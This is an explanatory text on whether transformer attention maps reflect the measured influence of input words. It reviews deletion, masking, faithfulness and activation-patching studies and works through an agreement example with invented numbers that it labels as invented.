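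It also helps to decide in advance how large an effect has to be to matter. If the minimum is 0.2, the analyst can subtract 0.2 from each effect and test whether the average of the results is above zero. For the eight sentences, 6 of the 256 patterns have a sum at least as high as the actual sum, so the one-sided p is 0.023.

A high p doesn't show that a word has no effect, since there may be too few sentences to detect one. To show that replacing "cabinet" with "drawer" makes little difference, the analyst has to rule out an average effect of 0.2 or more in either direction. This takes two one-sided tests, one after adding 0.2 to every effect and one after subtracting it. If all eight effects lie between −0.2 and 0.2, each test gives a p of 1/256. Both tests have to be significant, but they need no correction for multiple testing, because the average can't be above 0.2 and below −0.2 at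 once.

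## How well attention maps match measured effects

An analyst who has measured each word's effect can check an attention map by seeing whether the words with high scores also have large effects. Published results vary widely. In Abnar and Zuidema's small verb-number model, map scores and measured effects had a rank correlation of about 0.7. In some tests on recent chat models, attention is hardly better than random scores at identifying the influential parts of a text.

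### The 2019 dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained separate models for tasks such as classifying film reviews, recognising diabetes in hospital records and answering questions about news articles. Most of these models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes text in both directions and produces one state per word. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the states, and the model computed its prediction from that average.

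One study removed each word in turn and compared the change in the output with the word's attention weight. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, depending on the task and class. For short film-review sentences it was about 0.34, which means attention and deletion agreed on the order of roughly two-thirds of pairs, compared with half by chance. Gradients agreed with deletion better than attention did, with a τ more than 0.2 higher on average.

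Jain and Wallace next kept the states fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times. The output often barely changed, even when the original weights had been heavily concentrated on a few words. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitute weights emphasised "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. They concluded that a heat map of attention should not be presented as the reason for a prediction.

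Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), erased attention weights instead of shuffling them, and found that the weights were only a noisy guide to what mattered for the decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that such results don't rule out an explanatory role for attention. A model computes its weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network, so it might never produce the weights a researcher picks freely for one example. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged this possibility, and also that a prediction may have several valid explanations. The objection weakens the experiment with substitute weights but not the comparison with deletion, which changes only the input.

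When Jain and Wallace, as a control, replaced the BiLSTM with a simple network that processed each word separately, the average agreement between attention and deletion rose by about 0.375. This suggests that the mismatch comes from the BiLSTM, where each state mixes information from the whole text. Moving attention from one word to another may then change the output little. A small change after shuffling may therefore mean that several positions hold the same information, rather than that the words are unimportant.

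These experiments settle little about deep language models. The classifiers had one attention layer close to the output, so shuffling its weights changed only the final average. In a 32-layer transformer, changing the attention weights in an early layer also changes the states and attention weights in every later layer. A transformer also mixes information many more times, which should make its attention maps harder to interpret, although its residual connections keep much of each word's information at its own position. Finally, a classifier's output has little room to move when it is already 99% certain, whereas the log-odds of "are" over "is" have no upper limit.

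### One model's attention and another's deletions

Chlenski and colleagues compared attention with deletion in much newer models. Their main test used BoolQ, which pairs short passages with yes-or-no questions. The prompts told the models to answer only "true" or "false". The researchers deleted one sentence at a time from each of 3,270 prompts, including the instructions and the question, and recorded how each of the 27,516 deletions per model changed the log-odds of "true" over "false".

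They did this for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They ran five of these on their own hardware: Llama 3.1-8B and four Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For these five, they also computed attention from the position that predicts the answer and summed it over the tokens in each sentence. In a second test, they deleted single words, using a random sample of 10,000 of the 476,154 possible deletions.

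The table gives the typical r² between two models, which is the share of the variation in one list that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for:

| Comparison | Sentences | Single words |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer in both models | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Deletion effects in both models | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Mean attention in both models | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Rollout in both models | 0.86 | 0.82 |
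| Mean attention in one, deletion effects in the other | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Rollout in one, deletion effects in the other | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Among the five open models, the sentence-level correlation between mean attention and deletion effects was 0.005. The highest for any pair of models was 0.06, with rollout. Random variation between runs can't explain these low correlations, because the open models gave identical results every time and deletion effects from even the noisiest hosted models correlated at about 0.95 across repeated runs.

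Mean attention and rollout were each very stable across models but almost unrelated to each other, with an r² of at most 0.054. An analyst who switched from one to the other would therefore get a very different map of the same prompt. Rollout is probably stable largely because it is biased towards early tokens.

The drop from 0.45 to 0.17 for deletion effects was about as large among the open models, which have no run-to-run noise. A passage usually keeps its meaning without any one word, so most single-word effects may be too small and too dependent on each model's quirks to agree well across models. Because the models' effects matched each other so poorly, a closer match between attention and single-word effects would have been surprising.

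### Two reasons for caution

The near-zero correlations understate how well attention identifies the text that matters, because deletion effects can be positive or negative while attention weights are never negative. Suppose a model always attends most to the sentence that answers the question. Deleting that sentence lowers the log-odds of "true" when the answer is "true" and raises them when the answer is "false". Over many passages these effects cancel, so the correlation can be close to zero.

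Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the size of each effect, ignoring its direction. They also ran it on passage sentences alone, and then adjusted for the fact that longer sentences get more attention. The last row uses a different predictor, the distance that a deletion moves the first model's final state:

| Predictor from one model | All sentences | Passage only | Passage, adjusted for length |
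|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attention | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Maximum attention | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Change in the final state | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The passage-only figures are the fairest test because, when the analysis includes every sentence, part of the match comes from the question, which gets the most attention and has the largest effect. Within the passage, an r² of 0.14 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37. This relationship is real but too weak to reliably identify the decisive sentence in a single passage. The change in the final state matches the measured effects far better, but calculating it requires deleting the sentences and running the first model again, which is the extra computation that using attention would avoid.

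The other problem is that all these figures compare two different models. A model's attention might predict its own deletion effects better than it predicts another model's. The reported correlations limit how much better, because for any three lists of numbers, two of the correlations restrict the third. If a is the first model's attention, b the second model's attention and e the second model's deletion effects, then

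r(b, e) ≤ r(a, b) × r(a, e) + √[(1 − r(a, b)²)(1 − r(a, e)²)]

For mean attention among the open models, the typical r² is 0.904 between a and b and 0.005 between a and e. The formula then limits r(b, e) to about 0.38, or an r² of 0.14. For rollout the limit is about 0.18. These limits are rough because they combine typical values from different pairs, but they rule out a strong match with signed effects inside one model.

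For unsigned effects, the same calculation over all sentences allows an r² from 0.02 to 0.49. A model's attention could therefore be a moderately good guide to how much its own prediction depends on a sentence, but only a comparison within one model can show whether it is.

### Explaining a closed model with an open one

Providers of closed models don't release attention weights, and the results above give little reason to use a similar open model's attention map instead. Deletion is more promising, as long as the provider reveals the probabilities of the candidate answers. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their providers don't reveal these probabilities.

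Between an open and a hosted model, the typical r² for deletion effects was 0.40 for sentences and 0.13 for words. Choosing an open model whose log-odds match the hosted model's is a sensible start, because across the 55 pairs of models, those that agreed more on predictions also agreed more on deletion effects, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But high agreement on predictions can be misleading, because much of it comes from both models giving the same answers. Among prompts with the same correct answer that both models got right, the r² for log-odds was only about 0.2.

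The average also hides large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o and ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single passage sentence. In the top third, the same sentence had the largest effect in both models 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the remaining prompts. Chance would give 29% in the top third, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question gives 63%. Ranking the prompts by Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help.

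This check works mainly when the answer is "true", because a single sentence then usually states it. An answer of "false" often depends on something the passage doesn't mention, which no single deletion can reveal. The open model, Qwen, also did little to explain the closed models' mistakes. When a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two shared the most influential sentence in only 40–49% of the top-third prompts. It is therefore better to study a closed model's errors by running the deletions on that model itself.

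### Raising attention on purpose

Changing a model's attention tests the role of attention more directly than a correlation does. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they call function tokens. They hypothesized that these tokens pass information along a sentence, so more attention to them might help a model use distant words.

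They added a constant of up to 2 to the score of every function token before the softmax, in all heads and layers. Adding 2 multiplies the token's exponentiated score by about 7.4, but the weights must still sum to 1, so the final weights rise by much less. At the strongest setting, attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The effects on performance were:

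| Model | Random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 10 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Better at 10–30 tokens, slightly worse at 40–90, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse |

The evidence is thin because the models are small, there are only two seeds, and Dangal and Shakya verified the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens. They report results in percentage points of "degradation", which they define for attention but not for predictions, so it is hard to know how much a change of one or two points matters.

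Training has already adjusted every head's attention to help with prediction, so adding the same constant everywhere could easily disrupt some heads while helping others. The lack of a net gain shows that more attention to function tokens isn't automatically useful, but the attention they already receive may still affect predictions. Blocking that attention would be a better test of whether it does.

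Dangal and Shakya suggest that function tokens contribute through what their states contain rather than how much attention they get. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which they inserted commas near likely clause boundaries. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, while the same number of random content words lowered it by 0.029. Their explanation is plausible, but they inserted the content words at random positions, so the difference may partly reflect where the words were inserted.

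Another of the paper's arguments doesn't fit its own numbers. Attention was 90% weaker at 80 tokens than at 5 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and 82% weaker in OPT-1.3B. In a separate test, the models had to prefer the correct one of four invented names that appeared earlier in the text. With the correct name 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA in 58.5%. The paper presents this as the opposite of what attention would predict, but OPT's attention fell less with distance and OPT also did better.

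Comparing these two models can't settle the matter either way, because they differ in many respects. Within each model, success rose with distance even though attention fell, which is better evidence. But increasing the distance also moved the competing names further from the correct one, which may have made the task easier.

### Which words matter in a small model

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, looked for the most important context words without running the model again for each one. They divided every hidden state into one part per input token, plus a remainder that belongs to no token. The attention weights from the original run determine how the parts combine. Feed-forward networks are nonlinear, so they replaced each unit's activation function with its tangent line at the unit's actual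 input. The parts then add up exactly to the model's logits.

To score word k, they subtract its part from the logits, apply the softmax again and compare the log-probabilities of the next word:

importance of word k = log₂ p(next word) − log₂ p(next word, without the part from k)

In OPT-125M, these scores correlated only weakly with the attention weights in any layer, averaged over its heads. The correlation was highest in the first layer, before attention has mixed information between words, which fits the strong first-layer result in Abnar and Zuidema's experiment. Gradients matched the scores somewhat better than attention weights did.

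The importance scores are computed with the remaining words keeping the attention weights they had in the full text. The model would compute new weights if the word were really absent, so the scores are not measured effects in the strict sense. This makes the weak correlation more telling, because the scores depend on the same attention weights they are compared with.

Oh and Schuler then took the most important context word for each of 162,882 predicted words and examined how the two words were related. The best explanation was collocation, the tendency of two words to occur together, as with "wedding" and "groom". Two measures of collocation improved the statistical fit (the log-likelihood) by 6,151 and 3,195, compared with 1,982 for grammatical relations and 26 for coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing. These predictors overlap, and each figure counts only what the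 earlier predictors left unexplained, so the figures show the order more reliably than the exact proportions.

The highest-scoring words for a verb included its subject 61% of the time, compared with 40% for words chosen at random from the same sentence. The scores explain the verb's probability, not the choice between its singular and plural forms, so this result doesn't mean that the model often ignored the subject when making that choice.

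### Faithfulness tests on recent models

Many papers test explanations by removing or keeping words according to their scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in a popular version of this test. This version keeps each token's vector with probability equal to the token's score and otherwise replaces it with zeros, so a method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text and gets a better result.

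On film reviews with Llama 3.1-8B, attention from the last layer kept about 17 words on average, while random scores kept 80. In the original test, random scores appeared more than twice as faithful as attention (0.132 against 0.052).

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share π of the text:

(s₁^α + s₂^α + ... + sₘ^α) / m = π

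For example, if "keys", "cabinet" and "probably" have scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, the test keeps 1.1 of the three words on average. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, so the test keeps 1.6 words on average, but the words' ranking stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results into one figure, where higher is better.

With this correction, attention did better than random scores at choosing which words to keep, averaging 0.49 against 0.43 in Llama 3.1-8B and 0.46 against 0.37 in Mistral-7B. In these two smaller models, it did about as well as random scores at choosing which words to remove, with 0.77 against 0.78 in Llama and 0.51 against 0.50 in Mistral. In the larger Llama 3.1-70B, attention had the best average of all the methods for words to keep (0.62, against 0.51 for random scores) and the second best for words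 to remove (0.42, against 0.38).

The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with a form of attention, had the best average result in the word-removal tests for all three models. However, its developers chose how many layers it used separately for each dataset and model by looking at the same test results, which gives it an advantage over methods with fixed settings.

An older kind of test removes tokens outright, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and records how often the model changes its answer. The results below cover removal in steps of 5% of the tokens, and a higher figure means that the answer changed sooner. DeepLIFT, a method related to gradients, compares each unit's activation with a reference value:

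| Model and score | Long reviews | Short review sentences | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, attention | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, DeepLIFT | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, random | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B, attention | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-7B, DeepLIFT | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B, random | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

For film reviews, attention is clearly better than DeepLIFT and random scores. For BoolQ, it is worse than DeepLIFT, and in Llama it hardly beats random scores. A word like "engrossing" counts in a review's favour almost wherever it appears, but a sentence in a BoolQ passage matters only in relation to the question. Chlenski and colleagues found a near-zero match between attention and signed deletion effects on all four of their benchmarks, so the task doesn't explain that result. But they compared attention with the size of the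 effects only on BoolQ, so attention could match effect size more closely on other tasks.

Huang and Chan also repeated the corrected test with the attention weights frozen at their original values, so that each removed token lost its content but the model couldn't redirect its attention. In this version, several methods consistently beat attention at choosing words to keep. Huang and Chan take this as a sign that some words with high weights have little effect on the output. But the gaps were small. In both smaller models, attention's average was within 0.02 of the best method's and at least 0.06 above that of random scores.

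None of these tests compares explanations of a choice between two words. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, offer a gradient method that makes the quantity to explain an explicit setting. With y as the final state and xₜ as the input vector of token t, the score is

influence of token t = ‖vᵀ (∂y/∂xₜ)‖

where v is a direction in the space of final states. One backward pass gives the scores of all tokens. If v is the output vector of a word, the scores explain that word's logit, so an analyst could use U_are − U_is to explain the choice of verb. If v is the direction in which a small change in y would alter the predicted probabilities most, the scores explain the prediction as a whole. A third option is the direction of y itself, which explains how certain the model is.

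Liu and colleagues tested the method by removing tokens in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on a word-prediction task and a translation task. The versions for the whole prediction and for certainty beat established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Different settings can also pick out different words. In one demonstration with LLaMA-3.2 1B, "Columbia" most influenced the prediction that a person was "liberal" and "the South" most influenced the prediction of "conservative", whereas an attention map would be the same for both predictions.

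### Why the results differ

The choice of reference effect can matter as much as the attention map. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the sign of the deletion effects, the r² for mean attention rose from 0.002 to 0.20 with the same maps. Abnar and Zuidema had less trouble with signs in their verb model because they measured the change in the probability of the correct answer, which most important words raise. An analyst should therefore compare attention with the size of each effect and use the signed effects separately to see which words make the prediction less likely.

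How well attention matches measured effects also depends on the task. The verb model was an easy case because one noun normally determined its answer. Attention also does fairly well on film reviews, which contain words that express an opinion by themselves. Attention does worse when the answer depends on how several parts of a text fit together, or when the text contains no single piece of evidence, as with many "false" answers in BoolQ.

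Depth only partly explains how well attention maps match measured effects. More layers make maps harder to interpret, but DistilBERT's maps did far worse than the verb model's, although both models have six layers. In Huang and Chan's corrected test, attention did better relative to other methods in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in the 8-billion one, which has less than half as many layers. The task and what the model has learned may therefore matter more than the number of layers.

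The method of combining heads and layers affects the match even within a single experiment. On BoolQ passages, mean attention accounted for 14% of the variation in the size of the measured effects in another model, and rollout for 2%. Rollout had done better than raw attention in the last layer of the verb model, which had few layers and no causal mask. Huang and Chan used only the last layer, so their results provide little evidence about either combined map.

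Attention weights may still contain useful information even where these simple maps perform poorly. AT2, which weights the heads, and contribution weights, which use the value vectors, did better than plain attention in removal tests on models about the size of those in the BoolQ experiments. Much of the mismatch may therefore come from treating all heads as equally important or ignoring the value vectors that the weights multiply.

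## Running both methods on one question

In *Lost in Translation?*, Chatterjee, Schöffel and colleagues (2026) used attention maps, masking and sign-flip tests to study Medieval Occitan, a language of southern France. They wanted to find out which words in a sentence let a multilingual version of BERT predict whether a noun is masculine or feminine. Latin also had neuter nouns, which became masculine or feminine in Occitan, so a noun's Latin ancestor doesn't always determine its gender. Occitan articles and adjectives agree with the noun in gender, much as English verbs agree with their subjects in number.

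### Predicting gender with and without context

Chatterjee and colleagues trained the classifier in three settings, all of which included the noun's Latin ancestor and its Latin gender as input. The first setting added only the noun, the second added the noun and its sentence, and the third added the sentence with a placeholder instead of the noun.

| Input | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 0.808 | 0.665 |
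| Word in its sentence | 0.979 | 0.929 |
| Sentence with the noun masked | 0.977 | 0.902 |

The F1 score for the feminine is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of nouns labelled feminine that are feminine) and recall (the share of feminine nouns that the model labels feminine). Macro-F1 is the average of the feminine and masculine F1 scores. It suits this data because masculine nouns are about twice as common, so a model can reach high accuracy while doing badly on feminine nouns.

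Context clearly helps the model predict gender. Given the word alone, the model labelled "ome" ("man") as feminine, but it gave the correct gender when the noun followed "aquill", a masculine form of "those". How much context helps is less certain. Training adjusted BERT's own parameters in the two settings with context but not in the word-only setting, so some of the gain from 0.665 to 0.929 may come from the extra training.

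Masking the noun lowers Macro-F1 by only 0.027, less than the standard deviation across the three rounds of testing (0.097 with the noun masked). Chatterjee and colleagues interpret the drop as consistent with the noun's form providing most of the information about gender. The figures seem to fit redundancy better, since the articles, adjectives and Latin ancestor supply nearly everything the model needs even without the noun.

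### Attention and masking in the same model

The attention maps come from a layer with eight heads that Chatterjee and colleagues added on top of BERT. The noun's state supplies the query and the whole sentence supplies the keys and values. The noun itself typically received the most attention, followed by its article. No head specialised in a part of speech. The published maps, including one made with rollout, show two sentences, both containing the noun "cors".

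High attention to the noun is weak evidence that the noun's form drives the prediction, because by this stage its state already contains information from the article and adjectives. The added layer also has a learned bias that depends on distance, which may favour the article just because it is next to the noun. The published settings also turn on an option called "No Self-Peek", whose name suggests that the noun can't attend to itself. That is hard to reconcile with the maps, so anyone repeating the study should check the code.

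To measure effects, Chatterjee and colleagues masked words in the sentence, recorded the fall in the model's confidence in the correct gender, and averaged the falls by part of speech. They tested each average with 10,000 random sign flips:

| Part of speech | Average fall in confidence | p |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | +0.0026 | < 0.0001 |
| Determiners | +0.0010 | < 0.0001 |
| Adjectives | +0.0003 | < 0.0001 |
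| Punctuation | −0.0001 | 0.096 |
| Pronouns | −0.0002 | 0.997 |
| Verbs | −0.0003 | < 0.0001 |
| Prepositions | −0.0007 | < 0.0001 |
| Coordinating conjunctions | −0.0010 | < 0.0001 |

Both methods rank nouns first and determiners (which include articles) second, as the grammar would suggest. The results match only loosely, though, because the attention result concerns one noun and its own article, while the masking result covers all the nouns and determiners in a sentence, many of them unrelated to that noun.

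The effects of masking are also tiny. Adding the sentence raised the probability of the correct gender by 0.283 on average, over 100 times the effect of masking nouns and almost 300 times that of masking determiners. Redundancy and the averaging over irrelevant words probably explain much of this gap. A bigger concern is that masking conjunctions such as "and" raised confidence by as much as masking determiners lowered it. Conjunctions have no gender, so an effect of 0.001 may just be the disturbance caused by masking any word.

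The p-value for pronouns can't be a correct two-sided value. If it were, nearly all the sign-flipped averages would be at least as far from zero as −0.0002, which isn't possible with 23,893 changes in probability, each between −1 and 1. It looks like a one-sided p-value for a positive effect. If so, the two-sided value is about 0.006, and pronouns have a small but significant negative effect.

The part-of-speech labels came from an automatic tagger that was right for 71% of the words in a hand-checked sample of 60,000. Random errors would make the categories look more alike than they are, but systematic errors could create false differences. A better tagger would help, and *From Traditional Taggers to LLMs* (2026) reports accuracies of 72% for traditional methods and up to 88% for language models trained on several medieval Romance languages.

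The test also treats tens of thousands of measurements as independent, although many come from the same sentence or text. *Robust Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2024) proves that flipping the signs of whole blocks gives the intended error rate as the number of blocks grows. The Occitan corpus has 15 texts, enough for a two-sided p as low as 0.00006. A result that stayed significant when signs were flipped by text would be much more convincing, although 15 is a small number of blocks for that proof.

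The model in this study, like those in Jain and Wallace's experiments, is a classifier with an attention layer close to its output. The study is therefore a better guide to combining the methods than to how often they will agree in a deep model that predicts the next word.

### A procedure for the running example

An analyst can ask which words make a model prefer "are" in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet probably" as follows:

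1. Collect sentences, and fix the contrast and the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Compute two maps that are likely to make different mistakes.
3. List the words that score high in either map, plus any that the grammar singles out.
4. Add randomly chosen words with low attention.
5. Replace each word, and average the effects within groups of related sentences.
6. Test all the words together, with a correction for multiple tests.
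7. Report every effect with its interval, including those of the random words.

The first step can follow *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026). Its 1,200 prompts, half with singular subjects, combine nouns such as "key" and "keys" with nouns of the opposite number and connectors such as "to the" and "near the". One of its methods adds up the probabilities the model gives to "is", "are", "was" and "were", and leaves the model unchanged if the total is too low. The same check can remove sentences that the model would probably continue with some other word. Because nouns recur across prompts, the test should treat all sentences with the same subject noun as one group.

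The contrast is the log-odds of the correct verb form over the wrong one, and the smallest effect that matters might be 0.2. Setting this minimum in advance is especially useful when there are few groups. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses the permutation test only to support an effect-size threshold chosen beforehand, because few rearrangements are possible.

One of the two maps can be the plain mean over heads and layers. The other should be specific to the contrast, but the best choice depends on the model. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compared several methods on 29,000 sentences with subject-verb agreement. They explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms and checked how high the subject ranked. The mean reciprocal ranks were:

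| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Relevance propagation, attention constant | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Random scores | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit is best for GPT-2 and AttnLRP for Llama, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. In Llama, ALTI-Logit also gave a high score to the start marker. Arras and colleagues also found that Ferrando and colleagues had treated the first subject in each Wikipedia sentence as the correct one, even when it belonged to a different verb. Correcting the labels raised ALTI-Logit's score in GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81. All these figures measure agreement with grammar, so the analyst still has to measure each word's effect on the prediction.

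Testing random words can reveal important words that both maps miss, and it shows how large an effect an ordinary replacement has. An analyst who tested only words with high attention and found that they all mattered would not know whether words with low attention matter just as much. The random words should resemble the candidates in part of speech and number of tokens where possible, since replacing a noun usually disturbs a sentence more than replacing "the".

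In a long text, finding a natural replacement for every word may be impractical, so the analyst may need a filler token. Liu and colleagues repeated their removal tests with padding tokens instead of zeros, and their method did best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and task. They avoided start and end markers because these can act as attention sinks. But Qwen's padding token is also its end-of-text marker, so using padding doesn't fully avoid the problem.

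Suppose the analyst uses 40 groups of sentences like "The keys to the old cabinet in the hall probably" and gets these invented averages:

| Replacement | Mean attention to the word | Fall in log-odds | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The → My | 0.48 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| hall → halls | 0.13 | −0.35 | −0.45 to −0.25 |
| cabinet → cabinets | 0.09 | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| keys → key | 0.04 | 2.30 | 2.05 to 2.55 |
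| to → for (random) | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 |
| old → new (random) | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.04 to 0.06 |

With six tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/6 = 0.0083, which a two-sided sign-flip test can reach with eight or more groups. The matching confidence intervals are 99.2% intervals instead of 95%. Only "keys" and "hall" have significant effects larger than 0.2 in magnitude. The effect of "hall" is negative, so its singular form made "are" less likely.

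These results also fit a model that simply follows the first noun. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing a finding against explicit alternatives like this one. The analyst could do that by adding sentences in which the subject is the second noun, such as "In the hall the keys probably".

### Four possible outcomes

Each word in the invented example falls into one of four groups, depending on its mean attention and its measured effect:

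| Attention | Effect | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes ("hall") | The model uses the word, perhaps through the heads that attend to it | Patch those heads |
| High | No ("The") | Attention sink, redundancy, or information irrelevant to the contrast | Check the value vector; change redundant words together; redirect the heads |
| Low | Yes ("keys") | Indirect route, large value vector, or a few important heads lost in the average | Compare states at later words; read heads separately |
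| Low | No ("old") | The word doesn't matter here, is redundant, or has an effect too small to detect | Test whether the effect is below the minimum; change several such words together |

**High attention with an effect.** The two results agree, but the effect may still have travelled through other heads. Activation patching tests this by copying a head's output from one run of the model into another. For "keys", the analyst would run the model on the plural and singular versions, copy one head's output at "probably" from the first run into the second, and compute

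recovery = (log-odds after patching − log-odds with "key") / (log-odds with "keys" − log-odds with "key")

If the log-odds are 1.10 with "keys", −1.39 with "key" and 0.10 after patching, then patching the head restores 1.49/2.49 = 60% of the difference. The same calculation works for "hall" and "halls".

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied verb endings in 29 languages. They used patching to select the 20 heads with the largest effects for each comparison, then measured how much attention these heads gave to the subject pronoun, the verb's infinitive and the remaining tokens. In languages whose verbs change with the subject, heads that mattered in two languages tended to have similar attention patterns in both. Patching first avoids averaging over hundreds of irrelevant heads. However, the prompts were artificial requests to conjugate a verb,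 and the study kept only cases that the model got right, so it provides no evidence about the causes of errors.

**High attention without an effect**

Redundancy is harder to find than a sink, even when the heads seem to do exactly the right job. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In 48 sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced these heads to attend only to the distracting noun ("bed") and compared the probabilities of "blooming" and "made".

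The model's preference is scored on a scale where 1 matches a sentence containing only the subject and 0 matches one containing only the distracting noun. Redirecting the heads lowered the average score from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated "flower" as the subject. This may be because other parts of the network also carry information about the subject.

The exact size of the drop is uncertain. Two sentences had starting scores of about 4 because their reference probabilities were close together, and one of them met the study's rule for exclusion. Without both sentences, the starting average would be 0.79.

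Timkey and Linzen also redirected 500 random sets of four other heads. In 12% of their simulations, the random heads had a larger effect on the chosen pair of words than the subject heads did, so the subject heads' effect was not significant at the 0.05 level. For the full set of next-word probabilities, the random heads had a larger effect in 3.5% of simulations. Without the random sets, the drop to 0.72 could easily have been mistaken for evidence that these four heads have a special role.

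When an early word like "keys" gets little attention but still affects the prediction, its influence likely travels by an indirect route. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used patching to find the heads in Gemma 2B that matter for choosing between "has" and "have". The head with the largest effect spread its attention broadly rather than focusing on the subject noun, even when they weighted its attention by the value vectors. By the middle layers, words after the subject had also picked up information from it, so the head could get whether the subject was singular or plural without attending to the noun.

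They also showed that this head's output represents singular and plural as opposite directions along one line, and that shifting the output along that line reversed the model's choice of verb. They derived the line from English sentences, but the shift also worked on Spanish ones. For the "keys" sentence, the analyst can compare the states at "cabinet", "hall" and "probably" with those in the singular version, then patch these states one at a time to see which change the verb.

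Even models with the same design can carry information from a context word through different layers. In a small experiment in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), four copies of a two-layer transformer learned subject-verb agreement from different random starting points, and all were about 99% accurate. Blocking attention from the verb position to the subject in the second layer reduced three of them to chance accuracy. It didn't do so in the fourth, where some of the information travelled through the first layer. An analyst who blocks attention to a word in one layer and sees no effect should test the other layers before concluding that attention to the word is unimportant.

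Suppose neither word shows an effect when replaced alone, and the interval for "old" lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. The analyst can then rule out an effect of "old" large enough to matter. If the interval were wider, the analyst would need more sentences. The next step is to replace "to" and "old" at the same time, to check whether each was compensating for the other.

Testing a few random words in a long document can't rule out effects from all the others. Suppose the analyst flags 20 words out of 2,000 and tests 40 random words from the remaining 1,980. If none of the 40 has a detectable effect, up to 7% of the others, or about 140 words, could have one (at 95% confidence). Replacing larger blocks of unflagged text is a faster way to look for these words.
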